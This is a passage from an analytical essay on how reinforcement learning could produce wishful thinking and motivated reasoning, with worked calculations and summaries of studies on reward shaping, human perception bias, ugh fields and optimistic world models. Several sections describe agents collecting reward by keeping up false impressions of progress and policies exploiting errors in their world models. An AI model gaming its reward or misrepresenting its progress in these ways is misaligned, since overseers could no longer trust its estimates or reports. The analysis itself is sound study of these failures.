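If the hope ends within the credit window, the final drop cancels exactly the remaining reward, so the total is zero however long the hope lasted. A hopeful belief therefore earns net reward only when the window closes before the disappointment.

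If a thought raises the arm's estimate from 0.2 to 0.8 one step before the lift, it earns an immediate credit of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the window ends there, λ is 0.54, more than half the value of a real success. If the window includes the lift, the arm's error at the outcome is 0.6 lower than it would have been without the thought, whether the lift succeeds or fails. After discounting, this reduction cancels the 0.54 credit.

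The same cancellation occurs in potential-based reward shaping, a reinforcement learning method that gives an agent extra reward for apparent progress. The designer assigns each situation s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where s′ is the next situation. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the intermediate potentials cancel, so over T steps the return changes only by γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first term disappears as T grows, so the best policy stays the same. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses this form for robots that handle objects, with a learned estimate of progress as the potential. If a robot received the estimate itself as reward, it could collect 10 at every step by maintaining a false impression of progress.

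The guarantee has conditions that training often breaks. One is that the potential must be zero when an episode ends. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), programmers very commonly split experience into episodes of limited length, which may end in a situation with any potential, and this can change which policy is best. The usual remedy, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes, is to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. For a hopeful agent, that would mean subtracting from its reward whatever hope it still had when the episode ended.

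As Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but value estimates change throughout training. The agent loses 10 because it subtracts the same inflated estimate it was earlier credited for. If it recalculates that estimate after giving up the hope, it subtracts 0 instead and keeps the 9.

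The simplest actor-critic methods adjust the actor after every step using only that step's error, so their credit window is one step long. They rely on the critic's estimate to account for everything that happens later. This works if the critic learns that hopeful thoughts don't lead to reward. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a hope that always collapses at the next step, the critic's estimate falls from 10 to 9 after one disappointment and to about 1.2 after twenty. A familiar hope thus loses its reward, but a hope about something the critic has never seen could still earn the full reward at first.

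### Why success seems close

The same arithmetic favours believing that success will come soon. A reward of 1 is worth 0.9 now if the agent expects it at the next step, but only about 0.12 if the agent expects it in twenty steps. The table shows the value estimate for a 0.2 chance of success twenty steps away and for three beliefs that are more hopeful.

| Belief | Estimate at γ = 0.9 | Estimate at γ = 0.99 |
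|---|---|---|
| 0.2 chance, in twenty steps | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Certain, in twenty steps | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 chance, at the next step | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Certain, at the next step | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent gains more from believing that success is nearer than from believing that it is certain, and far more from believing both. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, gains little from believing that success is nearer and a lot from certainty. The prediction that wishful thinkers will see success as imminent therefore applies most strongly when the agent discounts heavily or the real goal is far off.

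If an agent believes that success will come at the next step, that step will refute the belief, but the agent can renew it by expecting success at the step after. Each renewal carries a penalty of 0.09. Over a window of five steps, an agent that always expects success at the next step gets a net credit of about 0.53. An agent that expects certain success in twenty steps and then counts down gets about 0.11, however many of those steps the window includes. The renewed belief earns more credit in any window shorter than twenty steps.

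If an agent enjoys its current value estimate at every step, a distant reward can give it more total enjoyment than a near one because the wait is longer. Caplin and Leahy mention George Loewenstein's model of people who postpone a pleasant experience so that they can look forward to it for longer. A reward that really is twenty steps away provides about 7.9 in total enjoyment during the wait, compared with 0.9 for a reward at the next step. An agent that wrongly believed throughout those twenty steps that success was one step away would get even more, 18.

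### A learner whose confidence grows with good surprises

Li and Radulescu (2024), in *Dynamic self-efficacy as a computational mechanism of mania emergence*, simulated an agent whose prediction errors directly change a belief about itself. The belief is self-efficacy, a person's confidence in being able to do what it takes to reach a goal, and the aim was to model mania, a prolonged state of elevated mood and excessive pursuit of goals. The agent uses Q-learning, in which Q is the estimated return of an action in a given situation. At each step it computes

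δ = R + γ × w × (highest Q at the next position) − (Q of the action just taken)

where R is the reward and w is self-efficacy. It then makes two changes:

Q ← Q + αδ

w ← w + ηδ

With w fixed at 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. When η is above zero, a good surprise raises w, which makes the next position look more valuable, so the next surprise is more likely to be good too.

Li and Radulescu placed the agent in one corner of a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 in the opposite corner, and set γ to 0.9 and α to 0.6. They trained it for 200 episodes of up to 200 steps each. Agents with η at 0.0001 or 0.00015 ended with higher self-efficacy than an agent with η at zero, and they valued positions across the grid more highly, including those far from the goal. A small change in w can do this because its effect compounds at every step. The goal is 18 moves from the start, so the correct value of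 the best first move is 0.9^17, or about 0.17. If w stayed at 1.05, the agent would value that move at about 0.38.

In a second grid, the agent could choose between a reward of 1.5 and a reward of 4 that lay behind positions with a penalty of 2. Agents with a higher η were more likely to pursue the larger reward, which Li and Radulescu compare to the ambitious goals of people prone to mania. This choice need not be a mistake, because if the agent incurs the penalty once, the larger reward is worth about 0.45 from the start and the smaller one about 0.42.

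On the first grid with η = 0.0002, self-efficacy rose steadily for most of the training and then shot up to the limit the program imposed. The highest values moved away from the goal to other parts of the grid, until the agent's highest-valued actions formed a closed loop. The agent followed this loop without reaching the goal, while its values and self-efficacy kept rising.

The equations suggest why. Normally an agent that keeps up a false hope loses a tenth of it at every step, because γ is 0.9. Here the multiplier is γw, which exceeds 1 once w is above 1.11. At w = 1.2, an agent that moves between two positions it values at 1 has a prediction error of 1.08 − 1 = +0.08 at each step, even with no reward. The loss that would eventually have cancelled the hope is now a gain, which raises w further.

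How easily w gets that far depends on whether negative prediction errors lower it. Li and Radulescu describe η as the agent's sensitivity to positive prediction errors, but their equation adds δ whether it is positive or negative. If negative errors lower w as much as positive ones raise it, they limit its growth, but if only positive errors count, w can never fall. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) proves that a potential's rises and falls around any closed loop add up to the same amount, and this applies here too. An agent that learned only from the rises could therefore gain confidence by going in circles, or by alternating between hope and despair.

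The evidence from people is thin. *Dynamic self-efficacy updating leads to optimistic overgeneralization* (Li and Radulescu, 2024) reports a pilot study in which participants learned that one direction of a clock hand brought money and another, at a right angle to it, did not. They then predicted the result for directions in between. Of 24 participants, 17 learned the task well enough to be included in the analysis. Those who said they tended to generalize from their successes switched more gradually from predicting a reward to predicting none, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation with self-efficacy was only 0.31, which could easily be chance in a group this small. A gradual switch is also an uncertain sign of optimism, because it can mean expecting fewer rewards near the winning direction as well as more near the losing one. The simulated agent's runaway confidence depends on the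 assumption that good surprises raise self-efficacy, which the study did not test because it measured self-efficacy with a questionnaire.

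## Threats that the agent learns not to see

An agent can gain as much by overlooking something bad as by expecting something good. Alexander's example in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* is a trip to Lion Country. If lions maul a traveller there, reward training makes the traveller less likely to plan such trips, as it should. But if the traveller recognises a lion in time and runs away, the day is still ruined. Because recognising the lion came just before that bad outcome, reward training would also make the traveller worse at recognising lions, and eventually one would attack.

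### When seeing the lion pays

Let seeing the lion cost 1 immediately, for the fright and the running. Missing it costs nothing at first, but an expected 10 after k steps, because the lion may attack. The discounted cost of missing it is 10γ^k, and accurate sight earns more reward as long as this is greater than 1:

k < ln 10 / (−ln γ)

For γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 21.9, so the agent does better to miss the lion if the attack is 22 or more steps away, and to see it if the attack comes sooner.

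| Steps until the attack | Cost of missing the lion, γ = 0.9 | Cost of missing the lion, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 21 | 1.09 | 8.1 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 8.0 |
| 230 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Raising the penalty for missing the lion from 10 to 100 only about doubles the limit at γ = 0.9, from 21 steps to 43. Making the agent more patient has a much larger effect. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 229 steps even with the original penalty of 10.

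These figures assume that the penalty for the attack is credited to the failure to see the lion. If the credit window is ten steps long and the attack comes at the eleventh, missing the lion brings a reward of 0 and seeing it brings −1, whatever the discount factor and however severe the attack.

In actor-critic methods, the critic is supposed to make up for a short credit window by estimating what will happen later. It can't if it relies on the agent's own perception, because a missed lion looks to it like empty grass. Suppose one grassy scene in a hundred contains a lion and the agent misses all of them. Ignoring discounting, the critic learns that grass is worth −0.1 on average, which is the cost of an attack (−10) spread over a hundred scenes. With a credit window of one step, the agent then gets roughly −0.1 for perceiving grass and −1 for perceiving a lion. Perceiving lions would score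 better only if they were in more than one scene in ten, so rare threats are the easiest to unlearn.

Fatal attacks make the problem worse, because a dead agent learns nothing. If a missed lion attacks one time in ten and an attack carries a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is still 10. But if only one attack in twenty leaves a survivor, the attacks an agent can learn from contribute just 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 per missed lion. That is less than the penalty for seeing one, so even an agent with no discounting and an unlimited credit window would learn from its own experience to miss lions. Evolution can still select against missing lions, because animals that miss them leave fewer descendants. A program that can start again can also learn from fatal mistakes. One reader in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* asked how AlphaStar, DeepMind's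 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had overcome the fear of checking the hidden parts of the map. AlphaStar could lose a game to an unseen army and then play another, and it trained mainly on wins and losses, so it had no reason to fear seeing the army.

### Whether later harm keeps vision accurate

The readers who told Alexander that later harm outweighs the discomfort of bad news were in effect saying he had counted the rewards over too short a period. One of them, KJZ, argued that the speed of the consequences is what matters. An injured foot hurts at once, so a person's gait adjusts quickly. A trip to Lion Country takes perhaps a few hours to go wrong. The tax authorities may take years to act, and the consequences of a mistaken political view are so delayed and so widely shared that they hardly train anyone.

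The objection is correct for lions if the credit window is long enough and the agent can survive the attacks. A real lion that is close enough to see will probably attack within minutes, if it attacks at all, and being mauled is far more than ten times as bad as a fright. The objection also explains why taxes are harder than lions, since k is small in one case and large in the other.

Alexander's example of the Bitcoin investor removes the later harm altogether, because misreading a red arrow as green does no later harm to someone who never sells. Seeing green therefore brings more reward at any discount factor and over any credit window. A visual system that maximized total reward would turn red arrows green for this investor, but no one's visual system does this.

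This refutes the idea that each perception stays accurate because of its own later consequences. Reward may still play some part in vision, and Alexander concedes that it might shape vision at the level of broad principles. If the parts of the brain that read the arrow also read traffic lights, an investor who came to see red as green would soon have an accident. The total reward for accurate colour vision would then keep the investor seeing the arrow correctly, although the arrow itself contributed nothing to that reward. This explanation depends on how narrowly the visual system can learn. People do acquire some very specific visual skills, such as reading, and if the visual system could learn an exception for one screen in one app, the reward for reading traffic lights correctly would not stop it from misreading the arrow.

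Alexander doesn't discuss the possibility that even a visual system that reward could train completely might read the arrow correctly for a lifetime, because reward can strengthen a misreading only after it has happened. Let θ be the chance that the investor sees a red arrow as green, with a reward of 1 for green and −1 for red. Under the policy-gradient rule, each red day raises the log-odds of θ by 2αθ(1 − θ) on average, so with α = 0.05 the calculation is the same as for the hopeful robot arm. If the investor starts by misreading one red arrow in a hundred, θ reaches 0.5 after about 1,080 red days, or six years if half of all days are red. If the starting rate is one in ten thousand, it takes about 550 years. Healthy people looking at a large coloured arrow probably make fewer errors than that.

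Alexander has a second argument, which doesn't depend on Bitcoin. If later consequences kept vision accurate, they should control behaviour equally well, but people eat brownies they know they will regret, while they always see lions as lions. KJZ's account can explain this difference, because a brownie takes years to affect health and a lion takes seconds.

### Patterns that are hard to read

The arrow is a poor test because it is too easy to read. A better test would use images that people often misread anyway. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, showed 60 participants a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and asked whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in the direction that meant danger, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within a few seconds. The shock depended on the patch, not the answer, and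 participants could win money for accuracy, so the only possible benefit of misreading the patch was feeling better while they waited.

Participants identified 68.6 percent of the dangerous patches correctly, compared with 72.3 percent of the safe ones. The gap was about 8 percentage points for the patches that were hardest to read and about 2.5 for the others, where it was not statistically significant. Participants also rated their confidence under a payment rule that favoured honesty, and these ratings showed a similar gap, so they seem to have believed their answers. In three further experiments the threat was a loss of money, and the gap ranged from about 4 to 17 points. It disappeared when participants stood to gain money instead.

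A larger prize for accuracy did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments. In the fourth, participants counted coloured dots and could take up to 40 seconds. The larger prize reduced the bias in this experiment, but only among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Caring more about the truth apparently helped only if people could use the extra effort to get better evidence.

This fits the idea that a desire can affect perception where misreadings are common, but it is much weaker evidence that reward trained the participants' perception. The dangerous direction changed between blocks of 18 trials, so someone who had gradually learned not to see left-tilting patches would have missed them as often when they were safe as when they were dangerous, and the errors would have cancelled out. The participants showed a general preference for whichever reading meant safety. They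 might have learned that preference from earlier moments of relief, in or outside the laboratory, but it didn't grow consistently during the experiments. The bias was, if anything, larger in the first half with shocks, while with money it grew in one experiment and stayed about the same in the other two. Engelmann and colleagues also found that getting a shock or losing money had no effect on the bias in later trials.

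### Declining to look

The traveller may notice only a large yellowish blob at the edge of vision, and has to turn around to find out whether it is a lion. Alexander points out that turning one's head is a behaviour, even though its purpose is to learn something. Reward training can therefore discourage it without changing how the visual system interprets its input. He thinks most people would turn their heads in this case, but people who are fairly sure they are behind on their taxes often can't bring themselves to open the budgeting program.

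An agent that fails to see a lion in front of it has a false belief, but one that declines to look may not. It may even need accurate beliefs to know where not to look. Alexander describes walking through a friend's kitchen while on a diet. He suspected there were brownies on the counter and was afraid he would eat them if he saw them, but he also didn't want to miss them. He looked at the edge of the counter and avoided the part where brownies were most likely to be, which he could do only because he had a good idea where that was.

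Not knowing can be unpleasant too, and this gives the agent an immediate reason to look. Let q be the chance that the blob is a lion and w the unpleasantness of continuing to wonder. If seeing a lion has an unpleasantness of 1, looking has an average unpleasantness of q. An agent that considers only the next moment looks when w is greater than q. If w is 0.4, it looks when q is 0.3 but not when q is 0.9. Like the reluctant taxpayer, it checks when bad news is merely possible and stops checking when bad news is likely. One of Alexander's readers suggested that evolution made "there might be a lion" even scarier than "there is a lion". In this model, w would then be above 1, and the agent would look however likely the lion was.

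Another commenter proposed that the brain has a separate reward for noticing. On this account, the part of the visual system that decides what to attend to is rewarded when something scary or exciting is happening, such as a lion appearing. Turning toward the lion depends largely on the brainstem, while opening an email is a high-level decision that responds to the ordinary reward for life going well. Alexander notes that other readers disputed parts of this. If the proposal is right, it would explain why people look at lions but leave letters unopened. Rewarding attention this way would also be much safer than rewarding belief, because an agent rewarded for believing in lions would see them in every bush instead of just checking a lot of bushes.

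Investors check their accounts less often after the market falls. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied daily logins to a large sample of retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008 and found that logins fell by 9.5 percent after market declines. The investors who did log in were generally more likely to trade after a fall, so the drop probably wasn't due to having less to do. Investors who held only bonds logged in more when the stock market was down, so the fall mainly deterred those who had lost money from it. These investors closely resemble Alexander's, since they were saving for retirement and checked far more often than they traded. The logins suggest that unpleasant prices affect how often people look, though they can't show whether anyone misread the figures on the screen. The effect is modest and may not be harmful, since the investors who tended to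 look away also traded less in falling markets, which might have kept them from panicking.

Ignoring an overdraft has a less obvious advantage. *The Ostrich in Us* (2025) used bank records that included logins and found that people checked their accounts more when they had more cash or had just received income. Logins dropped abruptly when the balance went below zero and dropped further as the debt grew. People with no money may have less reason to check, but the sudden change at zero is hard to explain that way.

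Looking away can also be the right decision. One reader in *Highlights From The Comments* observed that a lion will attack whether or not anyone looks at it, but a neighbour who wants to deliver a lecture may give up if nobody meets his eye. In social situations, what happens next can depend on what a person has visibly noticed. Fox, the commenter who defended reinforcement learning as a route to accurate beliefs, thought that people leave tax letters unopened because opening them really does hurt more than it seems to be worth, so the reward is wrong but the learning is working properly. In the lion model, if opening a letter carries a penalty of 5 instead of 1 and ignoring it carries a penalty of 10 later, then at γ = 0.9 opening it is better only when the later penalty arrives within six steps.

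### Ugh fields

Alexander borrowed the term "ugh field" for this kind of aversion from Roko Mijic, who used it in a post of 12 April 2010. Mijic described a person who gets into trouble several times for not answering official letters. At first only the consequences are unpleasant. Then planning an answer becomes unpleasant, and finally so does thinking about the letter at all, so the person turns to something more comfortable before making any conscious decision. The letter stays on the mantelpiece until a late-payment notice arrives with a fine, which makes the next letter even more unpleasant.

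Mijic suggested that the brain might use temporal difference learning, which changes each value estimate according to the reward prediction error. To calculate how the unpleasantness spreads, suppose an agent thinks about a letter, picks it up, opens it and then suffers a penalty of 10. All its value estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Letters opened | Value of opening | Value of picking up | Value of thinking about it |
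|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −7.5 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 3 | −8.8 | −4.5 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −9.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| Many | −10.0 | −9.0 | −8.1 |

With each letter, the negative value spreads one stage further back, and by the third, even thinking about the letter has a negative value. After the fourth, the agent will turn to a distraction worth −2 if it has one. It then stops opening letters, so its estimates stop changing and it won't find out if the letters become harmless. It also stops thinking about the letters, so it no longer has the worry that might have made it look.

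None of this requires reward to train a belief. The estimates in the table come from predictive training, and they were right about the letters the agent opened. Reward only affected the choice of what to think about. The agent mistakenly treats the distraction as if it had no further consequences, even though the fine for ignoring the letter is still coming. Its other beliefs then go out of date, because predictive training cannot correct them with evidence the agent never collects. As an explanation of human behavior, the account rests mostly on personal experience, and Mijic offered the learning mechanism only as a possibility.

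### Thinking that reward can partly train

Besides unopened letters, Alexander wanted to explain why people discount facts they have already seen, as when someone whose political programme has failed concludes that saboteurs must have ruined it. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* he notes that judging such a programme involves many small decisions that resemble turning one's head, such as which sources to check and how much attention to give each. It also involves deciding how far to change one's mind in response to each awkward fact and whether to make excuses for it.

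He speculated that thinking about matters as new as taxes and politics is spread over brain regions that reward can train and others that it can't. He also mentioned the alternative that evolution favored letting reward train some political thinking because this kept people happy, conformist and politically savvy.

A simple calculation supports his guess that a mind only 5 percent open to reward could learn not to check its taxes but couldn't learn to believe they were done. Suppose the evidence gives a 0.1 chance that the taxes are in order, and reward training makes 5 percent of the updates to the estimate while predictive training makes the rest. Even with a bonus of λ = 1 for a hopeful estimate, the estimate settles at 0.1 + 0.05/0.95, or about 0.15. Predictive training can't correct the decision whether to open the letter, though, because a decision isn't true or false. If leaving the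 letter shut brings 1 more reward within the credit window than opening it, training at 5 percent of the normal rate will take twenty times as long but will still produce a person who almost never opens the letter.

The same reasoning makes the proposal less necessary. Opening a letter is an action, and reward trains actions anyway, so we can explain why someone leaves a letter unopened without a special mixture of brain regions. The excuses are harder to explain without that mixture, because the person who makes them has looked at the evidence and still not accepted it. Alexander had no direct evidence that the brain divides its work this way, and he ended the post by asking readers for research on which parts of the brain reward can train.

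## Plans that rest on imagined outcomes

An agent with a world model can try out actions in imagination before it performs them. The robot arm might imagine gripping the slippery part from above, use its model to predict how the part will slide, imagine the next movement from there, and continue until the model predicts success or failure. After doing this for many sequences of movements, it carries out the start of the best one. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of training such agents as a loop. The agent acts and records what happened, adjusts its model to fit only those records, and then improves its policy using only experience that the model generates.

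In this loop, reward changes the policy. If it also changed the model, the arm could make an imagined attempt go better either by finding a better grip or by starting to predict that its present grip will hold. The second option would always be available, even if there were no better grip.

### When reward also changes the model

This is the condition Byrnes settled on in the comments on *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*: reward depends partly on the world model's output, and training changes the model to raise that reward. His school report example meets the condition better than his ocean view example. Byrnes thinks the brainstem may judge a view by simple innate rules, but it can't read English, so any reward from reading the report has to depend on the learned world model.

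A pupil who has learned to misread lower grades as A+ will also plan badly. Suppose seeing an A+ is worth 1, and studying raises the chance of earning one from 0.2 to 0.7 but takes effort that subtracts 0.3. For a pupil who reads grades accurately, studying is worth 0.4 and not studying is worth 0.2. If the pupil instead misreads a share m of lower grades as A+, studying raises the chance of seeing an A+ by only 0.5(1 − m), which is less than 0.3 once m is above 0.4. A pupil who misreads half of all lower grades expects 0.55 from studying and 0.6 from not studying, and so doesn't study. The pupil correctly forecasts what they will see, but the plan is bad because what they see depends too little on the actual grade.

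### Believing as a step in a plan

Imagined outcomes can also get into a plan even when the model isn't trained on reward. A planner that works backwards looks for an action that would achieve its goal, then for whatever that action requires, and so on until it reaches something it can do now. If believing is a kind of action, as PhilGoetz argued in *Backchaining causes wishful thinking*, such a planner can insert "believe this" as a step. It then accepts the belief as soon as it finds one thing that plausibly supports it, and never looks for evidence against it.

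This works well for physical actions, because most are reliable and their failures are easy to see. Someone who pushes a stick into a termite mound can pull it out and see whether it went in properly, so they don't need to estimate the odds, whereas believing something usually gives no such feedback.

Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 0.6 probability of working. If the steps are actions and the agent can try each one up to three times, each step succeeds with probability 0.936 and the whole plan with probability 0.72. If the steps are independent inferences, repeating them doesn't help, and the probability that all five are right is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. A planner that treats each inference as settled because it is more likely than not will value this plan as if it were certain to work.

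Looking for a single piece of support is also a weak test. Suppose a belief is as likely to be true as false, and ten independent considerations bear on it, each favouring the belief with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. A false belief will still have at least one consideration in its favour 97 percent of the time, and a true one almost always will. Searching for a favourable consideration and finding one therefore raises the probability of the belief from 0.5 to only about 0.51, whereas a favourable consideration picked at random would raise it to 0.7. Rejecting a belief at the first objection would be no better, because only 3 percent of true beliefs would survive, so the planner has to weigh the considerations for and against.

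This fits the definition of wishful thinking, although the test itself doesn't favor pleasant beliefs. The goal determines which belief the planner needs, and almost any belief can pass the test. A planner with the opposite goal would find support for the opposite belief just as easily. PhilGoetz adds that a planner working forwards from the present wouldn't have this bias, but would have far too many possibilities to search. He offers no experiment to show that people reason in this biased way.

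### When hope changes the choice

An inflated belief does practical harm only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the arm can choose option A, which yields a known 0.5, or option B, which yields 1 with probability 0.2. Its reward is x + λv, where x is what the chosen option yields and v is the arm's estimate for that option.

| Choice and estimate | Average reward | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
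| A, accurate (0.5) | 0.5 + 0.5λ | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| B, accurate (0.2) | 0.2 + 0.2λ | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| B, full hope (1) | 0.2 + λ | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| A, full hope (1) | 0.5 + λ | 1.00 | 1.5 |

If the estimate for A stays accurate, full hope in B brings more reward than A only if λ exceeds 0.6, meaning that full hope is worth more than 0.6 of a real success. Even with a higher λ, the arm might not reach full hope by raising its estimate in small steps. At λ = 1, an estimate of 0.6 for B is high enough to make the arm choose B but brings a reward of only 0.8, compared with 1.0 for A. Only estimates above 0.8 bring more reward than A, so the arm would have to jump from a low estimate to one above 0.8.

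If the arm can also inflate its estimate for A, choosing A with an estimate of 1 always brings 0.3 more reward than choosing B with an estimate of 1. Reward training then leads the arm to choose A and only overestimate how good it is. The two estimates would be tied if the arm compared nothing else, but reward training of its choices would break the tie in favour of A. Inflation therefore leads to a bad plan only when it is uneven. Here, the estimate for B has to rise by at least 0.3 more than the estimate for A.

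The agent is likely to inflate its estimates unevenly when it knows one option much better than the other. An arm that has taken A a thousand times has a thousand observations to keep its estimate for A near 0.5, while its estimate for B may rest on very few.

Inflation can also be uneven because some plans contain more inferences than others. Suppose wishful thinking doubles the odds of every step. A one-step plan that yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 is worth 0.5 but looks as if it's worth 0.67. A five-step plan that yields a reward of 4, with a probability of 0.6 at each step, is worth 0.31 but looks as if it's worth 0.95. The agent therefore chooses the worse plan, even though it inflated the odds of every step equally. Long plans with large rewards are more vulnerable to this inflation than short ones.

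### Training a model and a policy together

A planner can rely on imagined outcomes even if its model learns only by prediction. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) explains that more accurate models often don't lead to higher returns, and that policies can exploit the errors that remain. A policy that searches for high reward will tend to find the places where the model errs in its favour. Some researchers have responded by training the model and the policy on the same objective, which comes close to Byrnes's condition.

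Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, developed a method of this kind called MnM. For a single attempt, and leaving out discounting, the model and the policy both try to maximize the average of

log R + log(p/q)

over the outcomes that the model imagines. R is the return from an outcome, p is its real probability and q is the probability that the model gives it. The log R term favours imagining good outcomes. The log(p/q) term holds the model to reality, because it is negative for any outcome that the model imagines more often than it really happens. The agent doesn't know p, so it trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones and uses the classifier's output to estimate the ratio.

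The model that maximizes this objective is optimistic, giving each outcome a probability of pR divided by the real average of R. The method requires positive rewards, so suppose a failed lift earns 0.1 instead of 0. The real average is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the model predicts success with probability 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. Its forecasts imply an average return of 0.74, but the log(p/q) term lowers the total to log 0.28, the logarithm of the real average. The arm would still choose a guaranteed return of 0.5. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with a perfect classifier, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the real average return, so a policy that scores well on it must also do well in reality.

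An earlier method, VMBPO, uses the return itself where MnM uses its logarithm. The best model under VMBPO's objective multiplies the odds of success by an exponential factor, as Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker does. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this objective is approximately the average return plus a multiple of its variance, so it favours risky choices. Between A and B, a VMBPO agent would take B if its temperature, which corresponds to Caplin and Leahy's τ, were above about 2.8. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the prediction on a small problem where one state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and earned less than MnM, which chose the other state.

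In another of their experiments, random noise pushed an agent on a grid equally in every direction, but MnM's model predicted that the noise would push it towards the goal. The agent still learned the task faster than one that used Q-learning with a correct model. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the model predicted that the puck would move towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. In theory this shouldn't happen in a task without randomness, because the best model gives no probability to an outcome that never occurs. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute it to the neural network's limited capacity, which makes predictable events look partly random, so the model can still be optimistic about them.

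Another experiment tested what happens when the model is too coarse to represent obstacles properly. The full method steered the agent around the places where the model was wrong. Without the classifier term, the agent had no way to detect that its route existed only in the model, so it tried to go through a wall and never reached its goal. The error came from the coarse model, not from reward.

On harder robot tasks, this term discouraged exploration, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward and kept it only for training the model. According to their analysis, combining an optimistic model with the ordinary reward overestimates returns. Yet in a drawer-opening task, the value estimates were more accurate and more stable than those of MBPO, a method whose model learns by prediction alone. They suggest that MBPO's policy was exploiting errors in its model. *Simplifying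 Model-based RL* (Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2022) extended joint training to models that predict a compressed description of the world. Wei and colleagues report that this method's value estimates were consistently too low. Joint training therefore doesn't always inflate an agent's estimates, at least when some part of the training compares the model with real transitions.

### Optimism in small doses

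Mete and colleagues' agents come closest to Byrnes's condition. Their method treats each transition the model imagines as an action and applies the policy-gradient rule to it, so transitions that lead to more imagined reward become more likely. The model also continues to learn from real data, and the reward term has a weight of only 0.0001. When Mete and colleagues raised this weight to 0.1 in a task that required swinging up a pole for rare rewards, the agent performed poorly.

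Mete and colleagues added the reward term because agents that only fit their data can make the opposite error and underestimate good options. If an arm's first few attempts at a good option happen to fail, it stops choosing that option and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. A little optimism makes the arm try again and record the real result. P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed this remedy in 1982, with a bias towards reward that fades as data accumulate, but slowly enough to keep the agent exploring. They proved that the agent's model and policy then converge, on average over time, to the correct model and an optimal policy. Mete and colleagues mostly kept the weight on reward constant, which they acknowledge is probably too simple.

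The optimistic version of DreamerV3, a leading agent that learns in imagination, averaged 153 percent of human performance on 26 Atari games, compared with 97 percent for the original. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of the difference, and in Krull the optimistic agent's median score was lower than the original's. The method did help in some tasks with rare rewards, where exploration matters most. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) also uses optimism to guide exploration, but warns that a biased model can severely harm performance by misguiding the policy.

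### Training a model on real outcomes

Most planning agents avoid the problem by not rewarding the model for predicting high rewards. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari without knowing the rules, is a useful contrast because its model doesn't have to resemble the real game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that the model turns the current position into a list of numbers and updates the list for each imagined move. The numbers only have to help predict the next reward, the value of the position and the move that a search would choose.

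Training limits wishful thinking by reducing the gap between each prediction and its target, and the reward target is the reward actually received in the game. In board games, the value target is the final result, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the model predicts a certain win from a lost position, training lowers that prediction from 1 toward the actual result of −1. In Atari, the value target also includes a later estimate from the program's own search, so overestimates can still spread from one position to another, as they can in Q-learning.

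In Go, planning with this model worked as well as planning with the exact rules, even when MuZero searched for up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, more planning brought only small gains, and none beyond about 100 simulated sequences per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate.

Newer systems that learn a model and a policy together often keep a similar safeguard. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes one approach that trains the policy to imitate demonstrations and adds a separate objective for predicting what happens next.

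Reward can also train a world model without making it wishful, if the reward comes from outside the model. In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy inside a video-generating model, then test the updated policy in a separate simulator. They adjust the model so that training in it leads to higher returns in the simulator. If the model wrongly showed a weak grip holding, the policy would learn that grip and fail in the simulator, so adjusting the model this way would tend to correct the error.

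Across five sets of simulated tasks, this method raised the average success rate by 13.1 percentage points compared with a method whose model learned to predict video frames. The DRILL model's predictions of the next frame had 17 percent more error per pixel than the other model's. Kang and colleagues argue that ordinary frame prediction trains a model to reproduce backgrounds and other details that don't matter for the task. They have not yet tried the method on physical robots.

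## What happens when estimates stop tracking outcomes

A robot arm that overvalues every part in a bin by the same amount still chooses the best part, because it uses its estimates mainly to compare options. If its estimates are the same for every part, it has no basis for choosing between them.

### Too high, or the same everywhere

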